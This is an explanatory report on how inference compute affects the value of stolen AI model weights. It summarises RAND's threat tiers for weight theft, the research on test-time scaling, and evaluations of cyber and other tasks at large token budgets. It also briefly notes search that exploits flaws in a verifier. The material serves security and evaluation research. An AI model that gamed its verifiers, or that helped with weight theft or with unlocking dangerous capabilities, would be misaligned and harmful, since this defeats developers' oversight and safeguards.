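# Inference compute and the value of stolen AI model weights

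## Stolen weights and the compute needed to run them

Once built, an AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, that encode what the model can do. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model, so developers of the most capable models guard their weights against theft. The value of a stolen copy depends partly on how much computing power the thief has to run it. A model often does a task better when it computes for longer, so two holders of identical weights can get work of quite different quality from them.

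In a hypothetical case, a developer sells access to a model and caps each answer at 100,000 tokens, a limit few customers notice. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. The developer's own testers work under the same cap and find that the model fails at some dangerous task. Then someone copies the weights and runs them on other hardware, where a single attempt can use ten million tokens. The model may now succeed at the task, but the computing cost of each attempt is at least a hundred times as high. How well the developer should have protected the weights depends on both the model's ability with the longer limit and the cost of using it, which the tests under the cap didn't measure.

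### Training, inference and deployment settings

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a network of simple processing nodes, with each weight setting the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes on its examples. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which the developer pays once per model.

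Inference is the use of a model after training, when chips run a user's input through the finished weights to produce a reply, token by token. The computation this takes is called inference compute, or test-time compute in many papers, and someone has to pay for it every time the model is used.

For most of the past decade, developers improved models mainly by spending more on training. Bengio and colleagues report that since the start of 2025, improvements have increasingly come from refinements after the main training stage and from extra computation at the time of use. Much of that extra computation goes into reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before answering. Their report gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without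 reasoning answers "sugar cube" and defends the answer line by line, while a reasoning model settles on the coffee bean after also considering a pencil and a candle, which uses additional tokens. Longer chains don't always help, since some wander or repeat themselves, but the gains on hard problems in mathematics, software and science have been large.

A token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task. When a developer sells access to a model, it sets this budget as part of the service, along with the default reasoning effort, the maximum answer length, the number of requests a customer may send per hour, the price, and the safeguards that screen requests and replies. The weights contain none of these settings, although they do retain some safety behaviour from training, such as refusing certain requests.

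### What a thief gets and what a thief still lacks

The nearest lawful parallel to a stolen model is an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, describes the control a developer gives up by publishing. A developer that hosts its model can update the filters, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or shut the model down. It can do none of this to a downloaded copy, which nobody can recall. The holder can run the copy without any outside filter and can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, until it stops refusing requests or gains new harmful abilities.

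A thief is in much the same position, and may be in a better one, because the stolen model may be unreleased. In the informal post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee counts early access to an unreleased model among the stronger reasons to steal, especially if the model speeds up AI research.

A thief who runs stolen weights sets the token budget for inference, because the developer's customer agreements, hourly limits and prices don't apply. The model's design and the available hardware still restrict that budget.

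Someone who steals a model's weights must still supply everything else needed to run it. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in working memory, so running them requires many linked AI chips and the electricity to power them. The thief also needs serving software, which loads the weights and spreads the work across the chips, and people who can keep the system running.

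A thief could rent the hardware, but would then depend on the company that owns it. In discussing whether takedown requests could work for openly available weights, the US telecommunications agency NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are the most likely to rely on commercial data centres. That observation presumably also applies to a thief who wants to spend heavily on inference.

A thief's skill in running the model is harder to assess. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that a stolen weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research needed. But they class methods for running a model well and at low cost as a separate asset that the developer must also protect. These methods include quantisation, which stores the weights at lower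 precision to save computation, and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. A thief with only the weight file might pay more per token than the developer does, or get less from each one. In practice the gap may be small. Much of the know-how is public, and Banerjee suspects that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the developer's technical secrets as well.

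### How RAND priced the running costs in 2024

Much of the current discussion of weight theft goes back to an earlier RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies, and catalogued 38 ways to get at a developer's weights. The study also identifies at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked irretrievably.

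RAND concentrated on weights because they are the end product of a large investment in chips, data and research talent, which a thief doesn't have to repeat. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND named only two prerequisites for abusing a stolen model. The first is the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND thought this harder to keep secret than the weights, since an engineer could remember it and a thief might even infer it from the weights. The second is inference compute, which RAND put at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens.

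RAND also gives a price of "roughly $0.0065 per word", which is evidently a mistake. According to the study's footnote, three words make about four tokens, so a thousand words are about 1,300 tokens and cost about $0.0065. The per-word figure is therefore a thousand times too high.

At RAND's price, an answer at the 100,000-token cap in the invented case costs at most 50 cents, and the thief's ten-million-token attempt costs at most $50. The reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. It was reasonable to treat running costs as a detail at these prices, but the estimate is per token and doesn't account for how many tokens the thief would want. A thousand ten-million-token attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost $5 million at the same price.

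This view dates from 2024, before reasoning models came into wide use. It held that a model's capabilities were fixed, that running it cost a small fixed amount, and that the thief's budget did not affect how capable the stolen copy would be. RAND did not argue for the last assumption, but its calculation included no way for extra spending to change the result.

The assumption was once reasonable but now seems outdated. In their 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do treat the value of stolen research insights as dependent on the thief's resources, since a training recipe is worth little to someone without the compute, data and engineers to use it. They think this makes the threat more varied for insights than for weights. But if capability rises with inference compute, much of this reasoning should also apply to weights.

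### Operational capacity and security levels

RAND sorted attempts to steal model weights into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and existing access behind them. It then defined five security levels for developers, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attempts in the category with the same number.

| Category | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors | Matching level |
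|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | A hundred specialists, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
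| OC5 | A thousand specialists ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few top priorities | SL5 |

Each category includes the capacities of those below it. The sums and headcounts are rough thresholds on a continuum, and RAND acknowledges that it combines several kinds of strength in one scale. OC3 fits this scale awkwardly, since an insider in that category may have very little money or hacking skill and is placed there because of the access that comes with the job.

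RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum for each level. At SL2, a developer keeps the weights only on servers, not on laptops. At SL3, authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and at SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. RAND makes weaker claims for the higher levels. It says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of its opponents, but only that one could plausibly claim this of a system at SL5.

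The budgets in the table cover only the theft. RAND defines each as money spent "on the specific operation", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep that wording when they reprint the definitions in 2026. The figures exclude what the thief later spends on running the model, and there is no good reason to expect the two sums to match. A criminal group could spend its last million dollars on the break-in and have nothing left for chips. An intelligence agency could spend $10 million on the theft and pass the file to a state laboratory that has its own data centre. A disgruntled researcher might steal the weights for almost nothing and then sell them to a buyer of any size.

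Suppose, for illustration, that each thief could spend as much on inference as on the theft. At RAND's 2024 price, the OC1 hobbyist would get 200 million tokens and the OC5 state 200 trillion, a millionfold difference between holders of the same file. Real thieves' inference budgets would not match their theft budgets so closely, and RAND's scale does not separately rate what they could spend after the theft. Zhang, writing about the misuse of openly released models, offers a more flexible scheme that rates an adversary's finances, technical skill and infrastructure separately. It gives different profiles to a highly skilled group with little money and a rich group with little skill, which is appropriate if money buys capability after the theft.

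### Two opposed intuitions

Inference scaling may make stolen weights less valuable. When running a model cost next to nothing, a thief needed little more than the file. If the best performance takes long and expensive runs, the thief has to keep paying for compute after the theft, and most thieves have far less of it than the developer. The philosopher Toby Ord has made a similar argument. Banerjee similarly doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, since it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices.

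It is equally natural to conclude that inference compute makes stolen weights more valuable. More compute may bring out abilities that the developer's customers never see and its testers never measured. A thief could run the model without safeguards and use a hundred times the usual compute on the one task that matters to them.

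## How extra inference compute makes a model more capable

Both intuitions assume that extra compute improves a model's work. It often does, but the size of the gain depends on the task and on how the model's holder uses the tokens. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord compared training to an employee's education and inference to the time the employee gets for a job. An employee with ten minutes to write a report for a client produces a first draft, but with a thousand minutes the same employee can also criticise the draft, rearrange it and correct it.

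A model can use extra inference compute in two basic ways. Serial scaling makes one attempt longer, with each step building on the steps before it. Parallel scaling makes many separate attempts and then needs a way to pick the best one. Search methods combine the two by branching from partial solutions and dropping the weak branches. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating all of these as one "budget", because they differ in cost and fail in different ways.

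### Longer chains of thought

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) puts this at about 2N arithmetic operations for a model with N weights, plus a term that grows with the length of the text so far. A model that has to answer immediately can therefore do very little computation first, however hard the question is. If it first writes a thousand tokens of working, it makes a thousand more passes through its weights, and each pass can use the intermediate results already written.

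Writing more only helps a model if the extra text is useful, so developers use reinforcement learning to make it more useful. The developer sets problems with checkable answers, has the model write many chains of thought, and adjusts the weights so that chains ending in right answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the model that made this approach widely known. According to OpenAI, the training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one wasn't working.

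The o1 announcement included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. Accuracy rose with the compute spent on reinforcement learning in one chart and with the compute spent on answering in the other. Both charts showed compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along the axis multiplied the compute by the same factor. Suppose each tenfold increase adds ten percentage points. If a run costs $1 at first, gaining ten points raises the cost to $10, gaining twenty raises it to $100, and gaining thirty raises it to $1,000. A thief who doubled the budget would gain only about three points, while one with a thousand times the budget would gain thirty.

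Developers have since trained models to produce much longer chains, but training takes more compute as the chains grow. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes a competitive-programming model whose accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its response length. At an average of about 100,000 tokens per response, a single training step took around four hours on 256 AI chips. The researchers then split the work into parallel threads that each checked and revised their own answer over several rounds. This raised the total tokens per problem to more than ten times what was practical in training. So the length of the chains in training doesn't limit how many tokens someone can usefully use later.

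### Many attempts at one task

Parallel scaling has simple mathematics. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a task with p = 1%, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. At p = 0.1%, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. In general, when p is small, a 95% chance of at least one success takes roughly 3/p attempts.

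*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured how coverage, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves, changed as the number of attempts increased. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. On competition mathematics problems, a model with only 160 million weights went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000.

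These gains are large, but far smaller than the formula predicts from the average success rate. If p were 15.9% for every fault, 250 attempts would have solved nearly all of them. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain that the failure rate on each problem does fall exponentially, as the formula predicts, but problems differ enormously in p. After many attempts, most of the unsolved problems have a tiny p, so the average failure rate falls much more slowly, as a power law.

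If the success rates p of a set of tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so it takes 9 attempts to reduce it to 10% and 99 to reduce it to 1%. By contrast, 9 attempts at a single task with p = 50% leave a failure rate of only 0.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1), the average failure rate falls like k^(−b). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

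The same reasoning suggests why so many of these curves look straight on a logarithmic axis. With k attempts, a model mostly solves the tasks whose p is above about 1/k. If a benchmark has similar numbers of tasks at p = 10%, 1% and 0.1%, each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar number of successes. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a straight line from a more general theory, which also covers long chains of thought. They treat inference as a random walk over a graph of skills the model learned in training, and derive formulas for the compute used and the chance of success. Their theory also implies that the best method depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability. It mostly reproduces patterns already seen in experiments, so it is better for explaining those patterns than for predicting where a new model's curve will flatten.

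### Where more attempts don't help

The formula needs the value of p for the particular task, but people usually know only an average across tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts across a hundred similar tasks. If p is 1% on each task, 300 attempts per task will solve about 95 of them. If the model instead always solves one task and always misunderstands the other 99 in the same way, 300 attempts per task will solve only one, because each new attempt repeats the same error. *MOOSE-Star* (2026), on scientific discovery with language models, makes the related point that correlated samples are equivalent to a smaller number of independent attempts.

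When p is zero, no budget is large enough. Brown and colleagues ran the Pythia family of small open-weight models on competitive programming problems and got no correct solutions, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. They suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. But a run of failures can't prove that p is zero. If p were one in 100,000, there would be a 90% chance that all 10,000 attempts would fail. After ten failed attempts, a tester can't confidently rule out even a 20% success rate.

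Some tasks also don't allow a second attempt. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which a model operates apps and its actions permanently change the environment. The researchers couldn't run such a task four times and keep the best result, so they had the model draft up to four plans, choose one and carry it out. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest of the five low-cost models they tested, this raised success on 160 tasks from 48.7% to at most 51.2%, or four more tasks. If a single mistake sends a payment to the wrong account or uses up the only sample, k is one, and what matters is p, the chance of success on a single attempt.

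### Recognising the right answer

If only one of three hundred attempts is right, the attempts are useful only to someone who can identify it. Yang and colleagues write the overall success rate as the probability that at least one attempt is right, multiplied by the probability of choosing a right one if there is one. Making more attempts raises the first probability. The second depends on the verifier, which is anything that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a second model.

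Brown and colleagues tested a small Llama model on competition mathematics and measured its coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 increased coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they picked the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model trained to score answers, accuracy over the same range rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at most.

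Voting settles on the answer the model gives most often, so more attempts won't help if that answer is wrong. A vote will find the right answer if 30% of attempts reach it and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, but if 1% are right and 20% share the same mistake, the mistake will almost certainly win a large enough vote. o1's results fit this pattern. On AIME it scored 74% with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote among 64 raised its score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

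OpenAI also tested a version of o1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Under contest rules, which allow 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points. Submitting 50 of its candidate solutions at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without any method for choosing among them. Much of this apparent gain in capability came from greater access to a verifier, since the contest's grader identified the best solutions.

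A model can judge its own candidate answers when no test exists, but its judgments can be unreliable. Yang and colleagues compared selection methods on the same sets of three candidate programs, with five models and 100 problems each. Single attempts solved 419 of the 500 cases. Letting the model choose among the three candidates solved only 376, while running them on the example tests supplied with each problem solved 453. Most of the judge's shortfall came from cases where it returned no usable choice. Keeping the first candidate in those cases raised its total to 437. On mathematics, where there were no tests to run, judging with the same fallback did barely better than voting, with 186 right answers out of 292 against 182.

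Code and mathematics gain more from inference compute than open-ended judgement does, mainly because their answers can be checked. Tests can check a program, and a proof checker can check a formal proof. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a political forecast is well argued or a negotiating strategy is wise. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects the largest gains on tasks with objectively verifiable solutions and on tasks that take people a long time. Reliable checks also make reinforcement learning easier, so models tend to start with longer and better chains of thought in code and mathematics. In OpenAI's comparisons, human raters strongly preferred an early version of o1 to its predecessor on mathematics and coding, but didn't prefer it on some writing and language tasks.

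Even software tests are sometimes wrong. Brown and colleagues found inconsistent tests for 11.3% of the faults in SWE-bench Lite. Of 122 programming problems they checked in another set, 35 had tests that rejected some correct solutions. Tests that accept wrong answers are worse for anyone who relies on rare successes. Suppose that 1% of attempts are right and that a test passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the passing answers will be wrong, however many attempts there are. If only 0.1% of attempts are right, about nine in ten passing answers will be wrong. A holder with a weak verifier can therefore spend a great deal on compute and still have to check the results by hand.

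### Search and revision

A verifier can also guide the work before it is finished. AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, had one network that proposed moves and another that scored the resulting positions, and a search combined them to look ahead. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar division of labour to language models, using a verifier trained to score each step of a mathematical solution. The model wrote several possible first steps, the verifier scored them, and only the best went on to a second step, and so on until the solution was complete.

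This search was much better than choosing among finished answers when the budget was small. At larger budgets the advantage shrank and often reversed, apparently because the search began to find solutions that exploited flaws in the verifier instead of better solutions. Some of the highest-scoring solutions ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others were only one or two steps long. More search lowered accuracy on easy problems, and no method made much progress on the hardest fifth. When Snell and colleagues chose the method according to difficulty, they used a quarter of the compute and nearly matched the simpler approach, for example with 16 attempts instead of 64.

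They also trained a model to revise its answers in sequence. It improved on average, but it turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so they needed a vote or a verifier to choose among the revisions. Yang and colleagues give the condition for revision to pay. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

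(1 − p)r − pd

which is positive only if p is below r/(r + d). With d = 38% and, say, r = 20%, revising every answer helps only if the model starts out with about a third of them right or fewer. A model that can tell when to leave an answer alone has a much smaller d.

Snell and colleagues found that revising answers in sequence narrowly beat making separate attempts when a verifier selected the final answer. A mixture of the two worked best on harder problems. Later evidence is mixed. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) cites work in which sequential attempts did worse than parallel ones, partly because they explored fewer alternatives.

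Much of this work predates reasoning models. In August 2024, Snell and colleagues had to train special models to revise and check answers, because even strong models did both poorly when prompted. They expected future models to learn these skills in ordinary training. OpenAI released o1 a month later, and its successors do much of the revising and checking within a single chain of thought.

### Long agent runs

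An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. This lets it recover from errors that would ruin an answer written in one go. If a task has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, the chance of finishing without corrections is only 37%. If the agent notices every failed step and can retry it once, the chance rises to 99%. This calculation holds only if failures are visible and do no lasting harm, which is true of most programming but less true of dealings with other people.

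Long runs eventually exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, dealt with this by compaction. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary that replaced the older part. A single run could then continue for 5 to 30 million tokens in the main experiments, although any detail missing from the summary was lost. *PaCoRe* (2026) uses summaries for parallel work. Many chains of thought run side by side, the system condenses each into a short message, and the next round starts from those messages. The method reaches millions of tokens per problem, but the model needed training to combine the messages. On programming problems, a comparable model without that training did not benefit from the extra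 compute.

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit answers repeatedly within a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, resubmission added 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it wasn't. Without feedback, most runs ended before using up their tokens. On four of the five main benchmarks, at least 92% ended because the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Some of those answers were right, so repetition doesn't always mean the model is stuck. But a larger token budget may go unused if the model has no new ideas and isn't told that it is wrong.

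The same study compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs, at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
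| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The right-hand column counts ten runs as a success if any of them succeeded, which assumes a perfect verifier. This assumption matters most for HealthBench, which shows the largest gain and where a user would find it hardest to tell which of ten answers was best. On the three tasks with tools, splitting the budget across runs helped only near the largest budgets tested, because each run needed a lot of tokens to make progress.

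Splitting the same compute into several short runs helped newer models less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although the sample had only twelve problems. In 2024, someone who held the weights and wanted better results from a model would mostly have sampled it many times. With recent models, letting one run continue is often a better use of the same compute.

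### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested models on trivial counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant numbers or code added. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As it reasoned longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with distracting numbers and to about 80% with distracting code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors.

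The R1 result is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from ranking five answers to each question by length, and an answer may be long because the model's reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers varied the reasoning budget directly, R1 showed no such drop. They also designed these tasks to bring out the effect, and on standard arithmetic tests the models remained highly accurate as their reasoning grew longer. However, the drop for Claude Opus 4 is hard to dismiss because it appeared under both methods.

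Extra compute can also fail to help, or even hurt, in less artificial cases. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning failed to help, and could hurt, on questions that depend on factual knowledge. This makes sense, as a model usually can't work out a missing fact by reasoning for longer. On Yang and colleagues' app tasks, having DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its own progress every two steps cut its success rate from 48.7% to 34.4% and raised the cost by half.

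A larger budget can still help, because it doesn't all have to go into one long chain. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods on eight open-weight models and found that none was best everywhere, but that the performance of the best method at each budget improved as the budget grew. A holder of the weights has to find that method, though, and the search also uses compute.

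### What a holder of the weights can add

Paying customers can do much of this too, and they can also buy many attempts and test the results themselves. Someone who holds the weights can sample without the provider's limits and may pay less for each sample. Brown and colleagues note that many attempts at the same prompt can share part of the computation, and that a system built to do this costs less than sending separate requests to a chatbot service.

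Someone who holds the weights can also see the model's full chain of thought and its internal signals as it writes, and can train a selector on them. Developers often withhold this information from customers. OpenAI, for example, showed users a summary of o1's reasoning and hid the original chain of thought. *Chronos* (2026) describes one selector of this general kind, which scores chains of thought by how such internal signals change over time and adds very little computation. A selector still has to learn from examples of right and wrong answers, which are easiest to collect in fields such as code and mathematics, where good verifiers already exist.

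## What tests at large token budgets have found

A test score usually describes a model at one token budget. Someone who can choose the budget needs the model's capability curve, which shows its success rate on a set of tasks as a function of the tokens it may use. In a review of such measures, METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI agents, explains when a single score is not enough. Most curves eventually reach a plateau, where more compute brings little or no gain. One score taken on the plateau is enough if the curve flattens at a modest budget, but if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

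Most of the curves in this section come from long runs, not from separate tests at each budget. The researchers give every attempt a large budget and record how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The success rate at one million tokens, for example, is the share of attempts that had succeeded by that point. METR warns that this isn't quite the same as testing with a one-million-token budget, because an agent may work differently when it expects a short run.

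To decide whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate at the largest budget tested, B, with the rate at half that budget:

slope = (success at B − success at B/2) / log₁₀(2)

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A rise from 60% to 63% over the last doubling gives a slope of about 10 points, and anything below 1 point counts as weak growth. But METR notes that going from 95% to 100% can matter far more than going from 40% to 45% if a task has to be done reliably.

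### Cyber tasks at up to 50 million tokens

In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reported that the usual budgets in cyber testing had become too small for recent models. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation ran part of its private test suite on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each of which is one step of the agent's loop. Both kept long runs going with compaction or a similar method.

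Larger token budgets helped older models somewhat and newer models more. The newer models could productively use 10 to 50 times the tokens that typical tests allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Across the suite, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 1.4 tenfold increases, and the success rate rises by 25 percentage points. That is about 18 points per tenfold increase, or a little over 5 per doubling. At the same rate, the model would succeed about 48% of the time at 500 million tokens, but nothing in the example suggests that the trend would continue.

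At the 50-million-token limit, an AISI run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged from under $1 on easier tasks to $20 on most of the hard ones, and a few approached $100. At RAND's 2024 price of half a cent per thousand tokens, 50 million tokens would have cost $250. Part of the difference is probably that a total-token budget includes input as well as output. An agent's running history is processed again as input at every step, and this usually costs much less per token than output.

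A larger token budget can raise both the success rate and the cost of each success. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. In AISI's illustration, if every attempt used its whole budget, the model would need 2 million / 0.05 = 40 million tokens per success with the small budget and 50 million / 0.30 = 167 million with the large one. Someone who only wanted many successes, on whichever tasks were easiest, would do better with short attempts. The large budget is worthwhile for tasks that short attempts never solve. In both organisations' data on difficult tasks, cost per success first fell as the budget grew, then rose as more of the extra tokens went to attempts that had already gone wrong.

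These results come only from cyber tasks. AISI says its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to establish the true success rates. It also couldn't separate the models' contribution from that of the software around them, although comparing older and newer models in the same kind of software suggests that much of the difference comes from the models.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

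McFadyen and colleagues extended this work to other fields in June 2026. They ran three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct and five without. The study also uses AISI's results from two cyber benchmarks, which covered a partly different set of models and brought the total to twelve models.

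For each of the five main benchmarks, the researchers estimated the token budget that published tests usually allow and measured how much performance improved with a larger one. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the largest. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the published budget and the larger one tested.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold (points) |
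|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro both test software work. TerminalBench scores rose by 1.3 points when the token budget grew by only 37%, which is a fairly steep slope, and all six models were still improving at the largest budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget raised scores by only 0.3 points, which looks like a plateau, at least on average.

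AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two software benchmarks by about 25%. So most of the gain in software came by the upper end of the usual budgets, and a developer that tests at 1 million tokens would miss it.

The gains also vary widely between models. The average gain on FrontierMath was 11.7 points, with a spread of 11 points either side. The study used only twelve FrontierMath problems, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

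#### What happens without feedback

On Humanity's Last Exam, going beyond the usual token budget raised scores by 15.5 points when models found out whether their answers were right and by 8.3 points when they didn't. A thief asking a question that nobody has answered can't supply this feedback, so the lower figure is more relevant. On FrontierMath, the gains were nearly equal, at 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without. Models could run code on those problems, which may have let them check some of their own work.

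Even the figures without feedback are somewhat high, because they score each run by the best answer it submitted. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last answer, success fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. It did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a right answer kept it. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

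#### Where the curves flatten

The clearest plateau is on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria, where all six models' scores stopped rising within the usual 16,000 tokens. On AISI's suite of short cyber tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores leveled off early, while later models generally kept improving at larger budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models' scores leveled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.

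None of the seven benchmarks is dedicated to biology or chemistry. HealthBench is the closest, but its flat curve doesn't show that extra compute adds nothing to a model's usefulness in the life sciences. HealthBench grades a written reply, and the model has no tools and no experiment or program to check. McFadyen and colleagues suggest several explanations for the flat curve, including that the task depends on knowledge, that the grading model can't detect further improvement, and that their software is poorly suited to the task. Results might be quite different on a task in which the model could search the literature, run simulations or test designs.

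#### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's curve can lie above an older one's for several reasons, which McFadyen and colleagues separate task by task. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how many output tokens a success takes.

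This analysis covered six benchmarks, including AISI's short cyber tasks but not its single long exercise. Reach improved with each generation on all six, and reliability improved on all except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cyber tasks, reach and reliability improved most on the harder problems.

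Newer models achieved some results that older models did not reach at any budget tested. If newer models had only become more efficient, an older model with a large enough budget could match them, and a newer model's stolen weights would mainly save their holder money. The harder problems that a newer model can solve may still take many tokens each. AISI also finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

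### Time horizons at different budgets

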